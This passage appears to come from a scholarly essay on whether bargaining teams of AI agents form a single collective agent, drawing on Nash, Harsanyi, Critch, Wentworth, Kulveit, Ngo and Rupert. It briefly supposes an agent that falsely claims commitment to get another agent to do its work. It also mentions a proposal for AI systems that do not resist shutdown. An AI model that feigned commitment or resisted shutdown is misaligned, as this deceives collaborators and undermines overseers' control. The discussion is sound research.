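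This reply works well for the duty to tell. If the stock agent reliably reports what it finds, the checkout agent can rely on it whether or not either is conscious. The reply works less well for Gilbert's account, in which the parties owe each other their actions. A language model can apologise and change course when another agent complains, but it is much less clear that the model has wronged anyone. Zhang and Varshney may therefore be right that cooperation between AI agents lacks something, even if the agents can coordinate without it.

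The functional standard is still demanding. A model writing "agreed" does not show that it will act on the agreement an hour later. If the agreement drops out of the text the model can see, the model may behave as if it had never agreed, unless an engineer stores the agreement and shows it to the model before every step. Smith and Cohen also assume that agents are sincere, meaning that they never want one another to believe anything false. A model that claimed to be committed only to get another agent to do the work would violate this assumption.

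### Negotiated goals and assigned goals

Users often give a whole team its goal. The team can come to share that goal without negotiating, if its members take it up together. In an example from Gilbert's 2009 paper, Isobel tells Jake and Kirsten to go to London together. They exchange glances of pleasure and start working out the details. They now share an intention, although the idea was Isobel's and they never made an agreement.

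In Smith and Cohen's more exact account, a request commits only the agent that makes it, because the other may refuse. If the other confirms, the two have a joint persistent goal. The requesting agent commits first, which avoids a deadlock where each agent will commit only if the other does.

Under their rule, AI agents working on the same task may have no commitment to keep each other informed. Suppose a user separately asks the stock agent and the checkout agent to build the interface, and both confirm. This creates two joint goals, each between the user and one agent. If the stock agent then finds the interface is impossible, it is committed to telling the user but not the checkout agent, which may go on writing useless code until the user passes on the news. To avoid this, the two agents would also have to confirm the goal to each other.

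Assigned and negotiated goals can also end differently. In Smith and Cohen's theory, a request creates a joint goal that depends on the requester's own commitment, so the goal no longer has a purpose if the requester withdraws. If the user no longer wanted live stock numbers, two agents building the interface only for the user would have no reason to continue. But if they had negotiated the interface partly because it made each one's other tasks easier, they might keep it. An engineer could therefore learn something about whose goal it is by cancelling the request and watching what the agents do.

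A team with an assigned goal could still be an agent if it could rank and revise its goals. A negotiated goal is somewhat better evidence that the team is an agent, because it differs from what the user and each agent wanted at the start, though it may still be only a bargain between separate agents.

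## Whether bargaining gives a collective consistent preferences

An agent that prefers one plan to another normally keeps that preference until its values or information change. Two agents that negotiate a plan may switch to another even when their values and information stay the same, because their choice also depends on what each could get by walking away. If bargaining can still give them one consistent ranking of their options, that is a good reason to treat the pair as an agent with a goal of its own.

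### A bargain over three plans

Suppose the two coding agents, one of which wants fast code and the other readable code, have three plans. Plan A uses clever code everywhere. Plan B, their original compromise, uses it only in the function that takes up most of the running time. Plan C uses plain code everywhere. Each agent scores the plans by its own values. With the first agent's score listed first, the scores are (9, 2) for A, (6, 6) for B and (2, 9) for C.

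A plan is *Pareto optimal* if no other available plan is better for one agent without being worse for the other. A plan worth (5, 5) would not be Pareto optimal, because both agents do better under B. But A, B and C are all Pareto optimal, so the agents cannot choose among them by Pareto optimality alone.

The *disagreement point* is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Here it might be (0, 0), because the agents would go back to undoing each other's work. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers should choose the option that maximizes the product of their gains over the disagreement point. If an option gives the parties *u*₁ and *u*₂, and disagreement gives them *d*₁ and *d*₂, the product is (*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂).

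Nash derived this rule from four conditions. The solution should be Pareto optimal, treat parties in identical positions alike, and stay the same if unchosen options are removed. It should also not depend on the units each party uses to measure its utility, which is why Nash multiplied the gains instead of adding them. If the first agent multiplied all its scores by ten, adding the scores would favour A, but B would still have the largest product. Nash's proof assumes the parties can draw lots between options, but the rule can also be applied to a list of plans without lots.

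Now suppose the first agent's user allows it to keep a private, fast copy of the program if the talks fail. The copy is worth 5 to the first agent and nothing to the second, so the disagreement point becomes (5, 0).

| Plan | Value to each agent | Product from (0, 0) | Product from (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: clever code everywhere | (9, 2) | 9 × 2 = 18 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| B: clever code in one function | (6, 6) | 6 × 6 = 36 | 1 × 6 = 6 |
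| C: plain code everywhere | (2, 9) | 2 × 9 = 18 | Refused |

At first B wins easily. After the change, the first agent refuses C because it values C less than its private copy, and A beats B by 8 to 6. Neither agent's values have changed, the three plans would still produce the same programs, and the agents never make the private copy.

Calling B the pair's goal would therefore be misleading. A single programmer who preferred B to A would not switch to A after hearing about a third option and ignoring it. The pair did maximise Nash's product throughout, and this could be called its real goal. But that sounds more like a description of two negotiators than of one agent's aims, because the product includes the disagreement point, which is how well each member would do without the pair.

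The second agent might also dismiss the first agent's threat to leave over plan B, because the first agent gets 6 from B and only 5 from leaving. If the agents bargain this way, the pair still chooses B. But if the private copy is worth 7, the first agent would rather leave than accept B, and A is the only plan that both would accept. Either way, the pair's choice depends on what each member could get outside it.

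### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain assumptions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The theorem assumes that:

1. Each member has consistent preferences over lotteries, in the sense that it maximises expected utility.
2. The group's own preferences are consistent in the same sense.
3. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

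It also assumes everyone agrees on the probabilities. If the group must also prefer whatever all its members prefer, the weights cannot be negative.

With equal weights, the three plans score 11, 12 and 11, so the pair chooses B. If the weights add up to one, the pair chooses B when the first agent's weight is between 3/7 and 4/7, A when it is higher, and C when it is lower. A group that uses fixed weights ranks everything on one scale, so it avoids the contradictions that majority votes on linked questions can produce.

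The second assumption of Harsanyi's theorem is that the group is already consistent, so the theorem does not show that bargaining makes it consistent. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, assume less. They consider two parties, called principals, who want a machine to act for both of them. They prove that if the principals have the same beliefs, a policy for the machine is Pareto optimal only if it maximises some fixed weighted sum of their utilities.

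The proof treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are the two principals' expected utilities. The machine can choose between policies at random, so if two points are achievable, so is every point on the line between them. The achievable points therefore form a convex shape. A Pareto-optimal policy lies on the edge of this shape, where a straight line can touch the shape without crossing it. The slope of that line gives the weights.

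So if the two coding agents settle on one Pareto-optimal policy and keep to it, they behave like a single agent with one utility function. But the theorem does not determine the weights. Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that serving one party and ignoring the other completely is Pareto optimal. The parties have to bargain over the weights, and their outside options affect the result. Under Nash's rule, the agents settled on B when disagreement gave (0, 0), and B requires a weight of at most 4/7 for the first agent. When the first agent could keep a private copy, they settled on A, which requires that weight to be at least 4/7. A pair that bargains again whenever its members' prospects change may act as a different agent each time.

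Lotteries show more clearly how a bargain differs from a single agent's choice. If the coding agents can draw lots after the private copy becomes available, Nash's rule selects A with probability 7/12 and B with probability 5/12, giving them expected values of 7.75 and about 3.67. No agent that maximises a single expected utility would strictly prefer this lottery to both A and B, since a lottery can't be worth more to such an agent than the better of its prizes. A weighted sum can at most make the pair indifferent by giving A and B the same score, and it then provides no reason to draw lots fairly.

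### When the members have different beliefs

Harsanyi's result fails when the members disagree about probabilities. Critch and Russell show this with a robot that has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. It could instead give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to the split, even though they cannot both be right about the cake's color.

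A robot that looked at the cake and then applied fixed weights would not carry out the bet. Whatever the cake's colour, the robot would give it all to Bob if Alice's weight were less than a third, split it if her weight were between a third and two-thirds, and give it all to Alice if her weight were more than two-thirds. At exactly a third or two-thirds, the robot would be indifferent between two of the divisions, but either Alice or Bob would still do worse than under the bet.

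Critch showed that a Pareto-optimal policy must instead evaluate each party's prospects using that party's own beliefs, and must shift weight over time towards the party whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes. If party *i* starts with weight *w*ᵢ and assigned probability *P*ᵢ to the observations so far, its weight becomes proportional to *w*ᵢ × *P*ᵢ. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red, their weights are then in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1, which is enough for Alice to get the whole cake.

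The agents' weights can shift quickly. Suppose the coding agents disagree about how many users the program will have, and each week the first agent assigns 80% probability to the outcome that occurs and the second assigns it 20%. The first agent's weight quadruples each week relative to the second's. After three weeks the ratio is 64 to 1, and the second agent has almost no say in a program it agreed to share.

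Even so, a single agent could follow this policy. Critch proves that it is the best policy for an agent that thinks a coin toss has settled both how the world works and what is worth pursuing. Either the first party has the right beliefs and the right values, or the second party does. Each observation is then evidence about values as well as facts. Critch calls the coin a fiction. It would also be odd to conclude that readable code does not matter because one had underestimated the number of users, but that oddness does not rule out agency. The pair would have a consistent policy, though neither member would have chosen it alone.

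The result depends on strong assumptions. Each party must know what the other believes and still disagree, but in practice Bob might take Alice's confidence as a sign that she has already seen the cake. Both must also honestly report their beliefs and what they would get without a deal, though Critch notes that Alice could gain by exaggerating the latter. Finally, Critch and Russell say the parties must remain willing to uphold the contract after it has settled their bets, when Bob, who liked the deal before the robot looked at the cake, has good reason to abandon it.

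### Committees in which every member has a veto

Some groups have no weights and act only when every member agrees. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, uses such groups to model a single system that contains several smaller agents, or subagents. In Wentworth's example, one member of a committee always wants pepperoni on the pizza and another always wants mushrooms. The committee will trade a plain cheese pizza for one with either topping, and a pizza with one topping for one with both, but it will not trade pepperoni for mushrooms or the reverse.

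The committee's preferences are *incomplete*, because it neither ranks one topping above the other nor is indifferent between them. An indifferent agent would swap one topping for the other if somebody paid it a penny, but a committee whose members care much more about pizza than about a penny keeps whichever topping it has. Nobody can exploit the committee through a cycle of trades, since it never accepts a trade that makes a member worse off.

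Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any preferences over finitely many options, as long as the preferences do not go in circles. This makes committees a more general model than a single utility function. It also means that the "members" need not be real parts, because one can describe a single system with gaps in its preferences as a committee without finding any subagents inside it.

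If each of the two coding agents had a veto, they would be stuck with whichever plan they started with, because every move between A, B and C makes one of them worse off. If the program already uses clever code everywhere, the first agent refuses to change to B, and if it already uses plain code everywhere, the second does. The veto in effect makes the current plan the disagreement point. The agents reached B earlier only because they started out undoing each other's work, which was bad for both.

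Such a system also depends on its history, and markets are Wentworth's main example. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (Soares, 2023) gives a numerical version. Alice cares more about peppers, Bob cares more about mushrooms, and the market price is three peppers for one mushroom. An outsider offers 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. The market accepts if Alice owns nearly everything but refuses if Bob does. The price is the same in both cases, so knowing the price is not enough to predict what the market will do. Similarly, if AI agents bid for computing time with credits, what the team does will depend on which agents have credits left.

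### Contracts between the members

Soares, who works on AI safety, argued that capable members would not settle for vetoing offers, because vetoes make them pass up gains they could share. Suppose the market in the dialogue receives two offers. In the first, Alice loses one pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first offer and Bob vetoes the second. But if they accepted both, Alice would gain two peppers overall and Bob would have what he started with. Alice could then give Bob one pepper, leaving each of them with one more than before.

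Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that members with vetoes have an incentive to sign contracts that fill the gaps in their joint preferences. This argument changed Wentworth's mind. In their example, John and David share a pizza and receive random offers to swap it. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy, while David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom.

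John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have a mushroom pizza and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the swap, and if they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. These vetoes can stop them from trading mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, which would leave both better off. Under the contract, John gives up the first veto and David gives up the second. Together they now rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, so their joint preferences no longer have a gap.

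The contract might be unfair if one kind of offer is much more common than the other. If people often offer pepperoni for anchovy but rarely offer anchovy for mushroom, David loses many anchovy pizzas and gets few in return. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having John and David draw lots when they sign, so that each gives up a veto only with a certain probability. They choose the probabilities so that John and David can expect to have anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which suits both.

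Wentworth and Lorell conclude that gaps of this kind are unstable. As long as one remains, the members can gain by signing another contract, and they stop only when the group ranks its options as a single utility maximiser would. If they are right, bargaining tends to turn several agents into one. Their conclusion would also undermine the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to build AI systems that do not resist being shut down.

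Thornley replies that an agent can avoid these losses without completing its preferences. An agent that looks ahead and sees that anchovy will lead to pepperoni can accept the anchovy. An agent that doesn't look ahead will miss the pepperoni, but it won't know what it missed, so it has no reason to sign a contract. The argument therefore holds only if someone who looks ahead sets the preferences of agents that don't.

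This seriously limits the argument as a claim about all rational agents. It matters less for AI teams, where somebody often is in this position. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer or the training process could play this role. An engineer who notices that two agents keep blocking useful changes can quickly rewrite their instructions, even if neither agent recognizes the benefit.

Wentworth and Lorell list other problems. If the members disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no pair of probabilities that suits both. The value they place on an option can change as time runs out or as they learn more, so the contract would have to cover whole policies instead of fixed rankings. The bargaining might also break down. Soares adds that the terms depend on what each member considers fair as well as on the members' utility functions.

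In the dialogue, Wentworth gives the example of the pancreas and the thalamus, which both use energy but will not make side deals about it. Soares agrees that many real systems avoid being exploited but still pass up gains. Language models are much better able to make deals than a pancreas is, but a team of models that cannot message one another or rely on one another's promises may behave more like the organs than like John and David.

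### Hierarchies and coalitions of agents

A weighted sum describes how the members' goals determine the group's goal, but a group can also influence its members' goals. For example, a company may spend money to make its employees more loyal. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, wants a theory that covers influence in both directions. In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), Kulveit calls the whole a superagent and its members subagents wherever it is useful to treat both levels as agents.

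Kulveit thinks nobody yet has a good mathematical theory of such systems. A good theory would have to describe every level with the same kind of object, so one in which agents vote and produce a "contract" would not qualify, because a contract is not an agent. It would also have to represent goals and beliefs, and allow for conflict between levels, such as when a superagent gains agency at its members' expense.

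In the AXRP podcast interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit says voting theory describes how members influence the whole but not how the whole influences them. Markets cover both directions, but the interactions they allow are too simple, and members with less computing power can lose out to those with more. Kulveit also describes a "dictatorship" inside a person, in which one desire prevails and the others have no influence. This would count as a Pareto-optimal bargain in Critch's sense, which is a good reason to want a theory that can express more than Pareto optimality.

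A reader of Kulveit's post proposed a small formal test of whether several agents have a joint intention. A choice shows intent under this test if some combination of beliefs and utilities makes it the only best choice. Suppose two players can each show heads, show tails or toss a coin, and both toss. Each might have a reason to toss if it thinks the other's move depends on its own, as in a game where one player tries to match the other. But no utility function over the joint results makes two tosses uniquely best, because some definite pair of heads and tails would do at least as well. The test therefore finds an intention in each player but none in the pair. The coding agents would also show no joint intention by this standard if they drew lots between A and B.

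Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, goes further than Kulveit and suggests thinking of intelligent agents in general as coalitions whose members both compete and cooperate. Each member may itself be a coalition. *Coalitional agency* presents this view as an alternative to the idea that as AIs become more intelligent, their goals become more systematic until they converge on a single simple goal. The AIs themselves might prevent this convergence, because agents with many different aims usually have a reason to preserve the goals they already have.

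Ngo thinks a weighted sum of its members' utilities is too inflexible to hold a coalition together. If Alice's and Bob's utilities are both proportional to how much cake they get, maximizing a sum that gives Alice slightly more weight gives her all the cake. Alice and Bob also cannot foresee every decision, so they cannot bargain over each one in advance. Ngo suggests they instead bargain over *how* to make decisions, and choose a procedure in which nobody gains by lying. The best-known example is letting one person cut the cake and the other choose. For a coalition inside an AI system, Ngo suggests prediction markets for settling beliefs, auctions for choosing actions and votes for comparing values. One could then treat the market prices as the coalition's beliefs and the results of the votes as its goals.

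A critic replied that when the members of a coalition cooperate very closely, observers can no longer tell that it is a coalition. For example, the Portuguese man o' war is a colony of small organisms that cannot live apart, but it behaves so much like a single animal that people mistake it for a jellyfish. Ngo accepts that a near-perfect coalition would look like a near-perfect agent with one set of beliefs and goals, but thinks that realistic agents, even ones much more capable than humans, are too far from perfect for the single-agent model to describe them well.

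Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) give the most developed mathematical version of these ideas in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent an agent as a set of probabilities over outcomes, where a higher probability means a stronger preference. To combine agents, they raise each agent's probabilities to the power of its weight, multiply the results for each outcome, and rescale the products to add up to one. They define an agent's utility for an outcome as the logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome, then ask whether every agent is better off in the combination than alone.

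Suppose the first coding agent gives 90% to B, 8% to A and 2% to C, and the second gives 90% to B, 2% to A and 8% to C. With equal weights, the combination gives 91.8% to B and 4.1% to each of the others. Each agent's expected utility rises from −0.375 to −0.360. If they average their probabilities instead, it falls to −0.417. But the agents need to agree a good deal already for both to gain from the combination. If each gives only 60% to B, 30% to whichever of A and C it prefers, and 10% to the other, combining them in the same way makes both worse off.

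Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never benefit some members without harming others, and that when two agents disagree and there are only two possible outcomes, no method of this kind benefits both. With three or more outcomes, their preferred method can benefit everyone, as it did above, but for some sets of agents, no choice of weights lets them all gain. They also prove that when an agent gains by joining a group, the smaller agents inside it may still lose, which suggests that a stable alliance between two AI teams need not be stable within each team.

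These results assume that an agent wants what it expects. Lee and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that developers train language models to give high probability to the right text, so that probability acts as the model's utility. The assumption is less natural for an agent working on a task, which may fully expect its program to crash without wanting it to.

### Whether the parts are agents at all

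Another reader of Kulveit's post doubted that this approach would be useful. The reader argued that a human mind is not well described as several agents, and that this description is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. The reader also expected the first AI systems with general human-level abilities to have parts that differ in abilities and tendencies but aren't much like agents. If so, it makes little sense to ask what bargain the parts would strike.

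Kulveit answers that such systems will be composite in much the same way as a human mind, and that it is reasonable to model both this way. A composite agent need not be more powerful than its members. A university's Tea Appreciation Society, for instance, has a little agency of its own, but much less than the people in it. Kulveit adds that a mathematical theory would help specify how an AI system's values should change as it becomes more capable, because instructions in ordinary language may shift in meaning along the way.

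The first part of this answer is an expectation about future systems, and the reader who raised the objection did not accept it. The last part explains why a theory would be valuable if the parts were agents, but gives no evidence that they are. The objection is strong for components inside a single model. Lee and colleagues likewise say that the components in their theory need not match any circuit or persona in a real model. The objection is much weaker for teams, since two coding agents with separate instructions clearly have separate aims, and engineers can read the messages in which they bargain.

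### Which bargains last

Whether a bargain produces one agent depends mainly on what its members can do after they agree. If both coding agents keep their own scores and can renegotiate at any time, they have a truce and are still two agents. The truce lasts only as long as neither agent's alternatives improve too much, so a new permission or a faster machine could end it. A bet between agents with different beliefs is also fragile if the loser can leave, because the loser no longer has a reason to stay when the agreement matters most to the winner.

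A truce may also leave its weaker members badly off. In the interview, Kulveit argues that companies and states are kind to people partly because they need them. He compares this with countries rich in oil or diamonds, which tend to be less democratic because their governments depend less on their citizens. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, replies that Norway and Australia are democratic despite their natural resources, and Kulveit suggests that they had good institutions first. Plans A and B also show an agent getting less when it is needed less, since the second agent's share fell from 6 to 2.

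Giving each member a veto can make a group last without making it a single agent. Members have little reason to leave, since nothing can happen without their approval. But the group can't switch from one good plan to another unless the change suits everyone, so it will often miss opportunities that a single agent with the same information would take.

A shared procedure is more promising. When one side cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, they need little trust, because each does best by following the rule. The rule also works for cakes that neither side has seen yet. Two coding agents with such a procedure can form new joint plans without consulting their users again. They are still two agents with separate interests, but other people can deal with them as one as long as each agent expects to do better inside the arrangement than outside it.

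A bargain most clearly creates a single agent when it fixes the weights and prevents the parties from reopening them. Gilbert's joint commitments are supposed to bind people in a similar way, since neither party can cancel one alone. In software, an engineer can enforce the bargain directly, for example with a script that accepts only the edits that score best on the agreed sum. A more thorough engineer could train one new model to maximise the sum and delete the original two, which would leave no party able to withdraw from the bargain. By contrast, Critch and Russell point out that principals usually continue to exist alongside the machine that serves them and can still interfere with it.

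If the weights were equal and permanent, the pair would still choose B when the first agent was offered a private copy. The pair would switch to plan C only if the plans changed in value, as they would after the compiler update that makes plain loops as fast as clever ones.

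## The sceptical views, in which system-level agency is redundant, relative or untestable

A sceptic can accept that two coding agents with fixed weights choose as one agent would, and still deny that a third agent exists. The two agents, the weights and the script that enforces them already explain every edit, so "the pair wants fast, readable code" may be just shorthand. Other sceptics argue that whether something is an agent depends on how someone chooses to describe it, or that claims of emergent agency are usually too vague to test.

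### Whether a group mind explains anything

In *Against Group Cognitive States*, the philosopher Rupert argues that if a group has mental states, those states must help to explain something. People say that Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system. Suppose Microsoft then hires a programmer, Sally. Some committee members voted to hire her, someone sent her a letter, and others arranged her pay and office key. Once we know what these people thought and did, an intention belonging to Microsoft itself adds nothing to the explanation of her hiring.

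Rupert allows that the sentence about Microsoft may still be true. It was also true in 2000 that the average American family had about 3.14 members, although no family contained 0.14 of a person. Facts about individuals make each sentence true.

The same argument applies to groups that seem to solve problems. If 80% of the food in an area is at one site and 20% at another, a population of animals often divides between the sites in about the same proportions. The group appears to have worked out an efficient way to feed itself. But a single great tit also divides its visits in proportion to the food it has found at each site, so a hundred great tits will divide between the sites in about the same proportions without any group-level thinking.

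AI teams suit this argument even better than companies do, because an engineer can log every message and rerun the whole episode, which nobody can do with a company. When the three reviewers released a program that none of them wanted to release, their answers and the voting rule explained why. *Group Cognition & Explanatory Simplicity* (2012) sums up Rupert's position that wherever someone explains intelligent behaviour by a group mind, there is a simpler explanation that uses only the minds of individuals.

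Critics reply that this argument would also rule out individual minds, since neurons could in principle explain everything a person does. Rupert answers that beliefs and neurons are different kinds of thing, and that psychology describes patterns that neuroscience has no natural way to express. But a group's belief and a member's belief are supposed to be the same kind of thing, so if the members' beliefs already explain what happened, a group belief is redundant. Rupert also points out that people have first-person evidence of their own cognitive states.

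This answer is weaker for some AI systems than for companies. No part of the shop that orders its own stock has a goal of its own that could make the system's goal redundant. The same is true of the actor and the critic. We also lack first-person evidence about what goes on in a language model. Rupert's objection is therefore strongest against teams of capable agents and much weaker against agents made of parts that are not agents.

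### Explanations that survive a change of members

The best reply to Rupert is that some generalisations about a group remain true when its members change. Suppose a company runs a team of AI reviewers for a year and replaces every model twice. Throughout the year, anyone could predict the team's decisions from the rule that it never releases a program it cannot withdraw. An explanation based on the habits of the models used in January would no longer work by June. Bedau made a similar point about traffic jams, which can be explained by the density of traffic whichever cars are on the road.

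List and Pettit also argue, on practical grounds, that a group's attitudes depend on its members' attitudes in such a complex way that we could hardly deal with the group if we thought only about individuals. Rupert (2019), in *Group Minds and Natural Kinds*, finds this puzzling, because their own book explains which members should vote on which premises, so a lobbyist who read it would know exactly whom to approach.

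Rupert also considers a court in which every judge votes to uphold a conviction although none of them believes the defendant is guilty. One judge may feel bound by precedent, and another may fear a riot. The judges' beliefs about the defendant and about how the court should decide together explain the ruling, so there is no need to say that the court believes something its members do not.

Rupert could say the same about the replaced reviewers. If each new model read the team's rule and followed it, the written rule and the models' acceptance of it explain why the team's behaviour stayed the same. This is a good answer when the team always keeps its commitment in the same way, but it is less convincing if the reviewers vote in January, give one member a veto in June and write an automatic check in September. The individual explanations then have little in common except the result, and someone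 who knew only those explanations could not predict what the team would do after the next change. It still matters whether the team found the three methods itself, because an engineer might have arranged them all.

Another reason for Rupert's doubt is that groups tend to be less flexible than their members. The US Supreme Court decides cases and does little else, while each justice can also cook dinner or tell a joke. A person, by contrast, is more flexible than any specialised part of their brain. By this standard, a team of general-purpose models that only reviews software is a worse candidate for a mind than one model with several narrow tools.

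None of this proves that group minds are impossible, and Rupert regards the question as empirical. *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* takes a similar view of existing cases. People working together can solve problems that none of them could solve alone, but the paper argues that this is no reason to attribute cognitive states to the group.

### The choices behind a judgment of agency

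Dennett contrasts the intentional stance with the physical stance, which predicts what something will do from the laws of physics, and the design stance, which predicts it from what the thing was built to do. If an agent is whatever we can usefully predict with the intentional stance, then whether something is an agent seems to depend on who is predicting it. A customer who sees only the team's releases may find it very useful to attribute "beliefs" to the team, while someone who has read the reviewers' voting script may have no use for them.

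Abel and colleagues argue that agency always depends on a frame of reference. They start from a definition close to Barandiaran's, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts in pursuit of it. An observer must make a choice before judging each of these, and the four choices together make up the frame. For the team of reviewers, the choices might look like this:

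| Choice | A frame that favours calling the team an agent | A frame that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Where the boundary lies | Around the reviewers, their shared record and the release script | Around the reviewers alone, so that something else does the releasing |
| Which causal variables to use | The team's decision and its consequences | Each reviewer's vote, with no variable for the team |
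| What counts as pursuing a goal | The goal helps to predict what the team releases | The goal must also have come from the team |
| What counts as adapting | Different decisions when the evidence changes | A change in the rule for reaching decisions |

The choice of variables matters because, as Kenton and colleagues found, the same system can contain an agent under one set of variables and none under another. The choice about goals matters because goals are easy to invent. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Some principle has to exclude such goals, and Abel and colleagues think any such principle comes from outside the system.

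A program can be adaptive in one sense and not in another. If it has a fixed rule for turning inputs into actions, its actions change whenever its input changes, but the rule stays the same.

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, go further and argue that agency is something people attribute to one another in social life, not a property of individuals. In their view, this attribution can vary with the observer and the legal setting. They warn that companies may benefit from calling AI models agents, because the label can shift blame from the developers to the software. A company could similarly blame a bad release on "the team's decision", although an engineer chose the voting rule. This is a good reason to ask who gains from the label, but the label could still be accurate even if a company benefits from it.

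### Whether relative means subjective

Kagan and colleagues object that the frame-dependent view makes agency a property of somebody's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. They instead propose a measurable necessary condition, based on their three classes of information processing. Class I systems react to inputs without memory. Class II systems have internal states but process information by fixed rules. Class III systems change their rules through their own activity. Kagan and colleagues hold that only Class III systems can be agents.

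This condition is more precise than most, but whether a system meets it still depends on where we draw the system's boundary. A language model whose weights never change looks like a Class II system. If we draw the boundary around the model and a file in which it rewrites its own instructions, the combination looks more like Class III. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that boundaries are fuzzy, especially when one system operates inside another. Their examples also show how much the classification depends on the way a system is described. They put on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although the two names usually refer to the same device.

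A better reply is that agency is relative, but that this does not make it subjective. A passenger on a train may be at rest relative to the carriage and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground, and neither speed is a matter of opinion. In *True Believers*, Dennett imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone. Dennett argued that they would still miss something objective, because a stockbroker can place the same order through many different movements, and only a description in terms of beliefs and desires shows what those movements have in common.

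The comparison with speed is limited because physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, whereas Abel and colleagues leave a mathematical definition of their frames to future work. They also say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. For now, researchers can at least state their frame and check whether small, reasonable changes to it reverse the result.

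Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, treats the choice of frame as a choice of model. Calling something an agent compresses a lot of behaviour into a short description, and the description is worth using if it predicts well. Hallgren's main example is a slime mould, a single-celled organism that can find the shortest route through a maze to food. If researchers cut that route, it finds the next best one. Hallgren describes how four fields would treat it:

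- Control theorists model the mould as a network of feedback loops, and predict that it will not learn from one trial to the next.
- Cognitive scientists would probably deny that it is an agent, and predict that it will carry no knowledge from one maze to another.
- Developmental biologists see regions of the mould as small agents with local goals, and predict that it will adapt to new disturbances.
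- Computer scientists see a distributed search without real agency, and predict that it will do worse in more complex mazes.

Hallgren concludes that none of these models is simply wrong, because each is useful for different purposes. But treating agency as a modelling strategy does not make every attribution equally good, because an experiment can decide between models that make different predictions. For example, if a mould that had solved one maze were reliably quicker in the next, we would have a reason to prefer a model with memory, whatever our field.

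*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) replies that predictive success never establishes real agency. The intentional stance describes how we anticipate behaviour, and a system we treat as having beliefs may have none that mean anything to it. This objection matters if we are asking whether an AI team deserves blame, but much less if we are asking whether the team will pursue a goal that tests of its individual members missed, because a reliable prediction is enough to answer the second question.

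### Claims that fit every outcome

A claim that a team of AI agents has developed a mind of its own gives us no information about the team if every behaviour can be made to fit it. Someone could interpret agreement among the agents as unity, argument as deliberation, and inaction as waiting. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, complain that researchers usually discuss emergence so informally that nobody can compare their claims or meaningfully dispute them.

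Edmund Ronald, Moshe Sipper and Mathieu Capcarrère proposed a test of emergence in 1999, in a paper called *Design, Observation, Surprise!* They worked on artificial life, where researchers often applied the word to their own simulations. Their test has three conditions:

1. A designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its parts in one language.
2. An observer who knows the design describes the behaviour of the whole system in another language.
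3. The link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

The test has some merit. The observer must understand the design, so a phenomenon does not count as emergent just because the observer doesn't know the code, and the two languages make the observer distinguish the parts from the whole. But the last condition, surprise, depends on the observer. The jam on the circular track may amaze a student but not an experienced traffic engineer. By this test, it is emergent only for the student, although neither is wrong about the cars. A phenomenon could also stop being emergent once someone explained it well, because the surprise would wear off.

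### How the choice of metric can create a jump

A dispute about single language models shows how a claim of emergence can depend on how researchers measure it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. This definition concerns model size, not interaction between agents. In one well-known case, a model with 13 billion parameters got 8% of three-digit additions right, while one with 175 billion got 80%.

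In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many such jumps were produced by the way performance was measured. The usual measure, accuracy, gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets a five-digit answer right with probability *p*⁵. As *p* rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, accuracy rises from 3% to 33% to 77%, so steady improvement on single digits looks like a sudden jump in arithmetic ability. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong digits instead, the improvement looked smooth.

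Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, object that counting correct digits is a strange way to judge arithmetic. The answer 4237 + 5487 = 2724 has only one wrong digit but is 7,000 too low. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that a measure for multiple-choice questions should reflect whether a model can tell right options from wrong ones, and reports jumps in performance that remain on continuous measures. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) argues that an apparent new ability may reflect developers using their knowledge of a test when training some models and not others.

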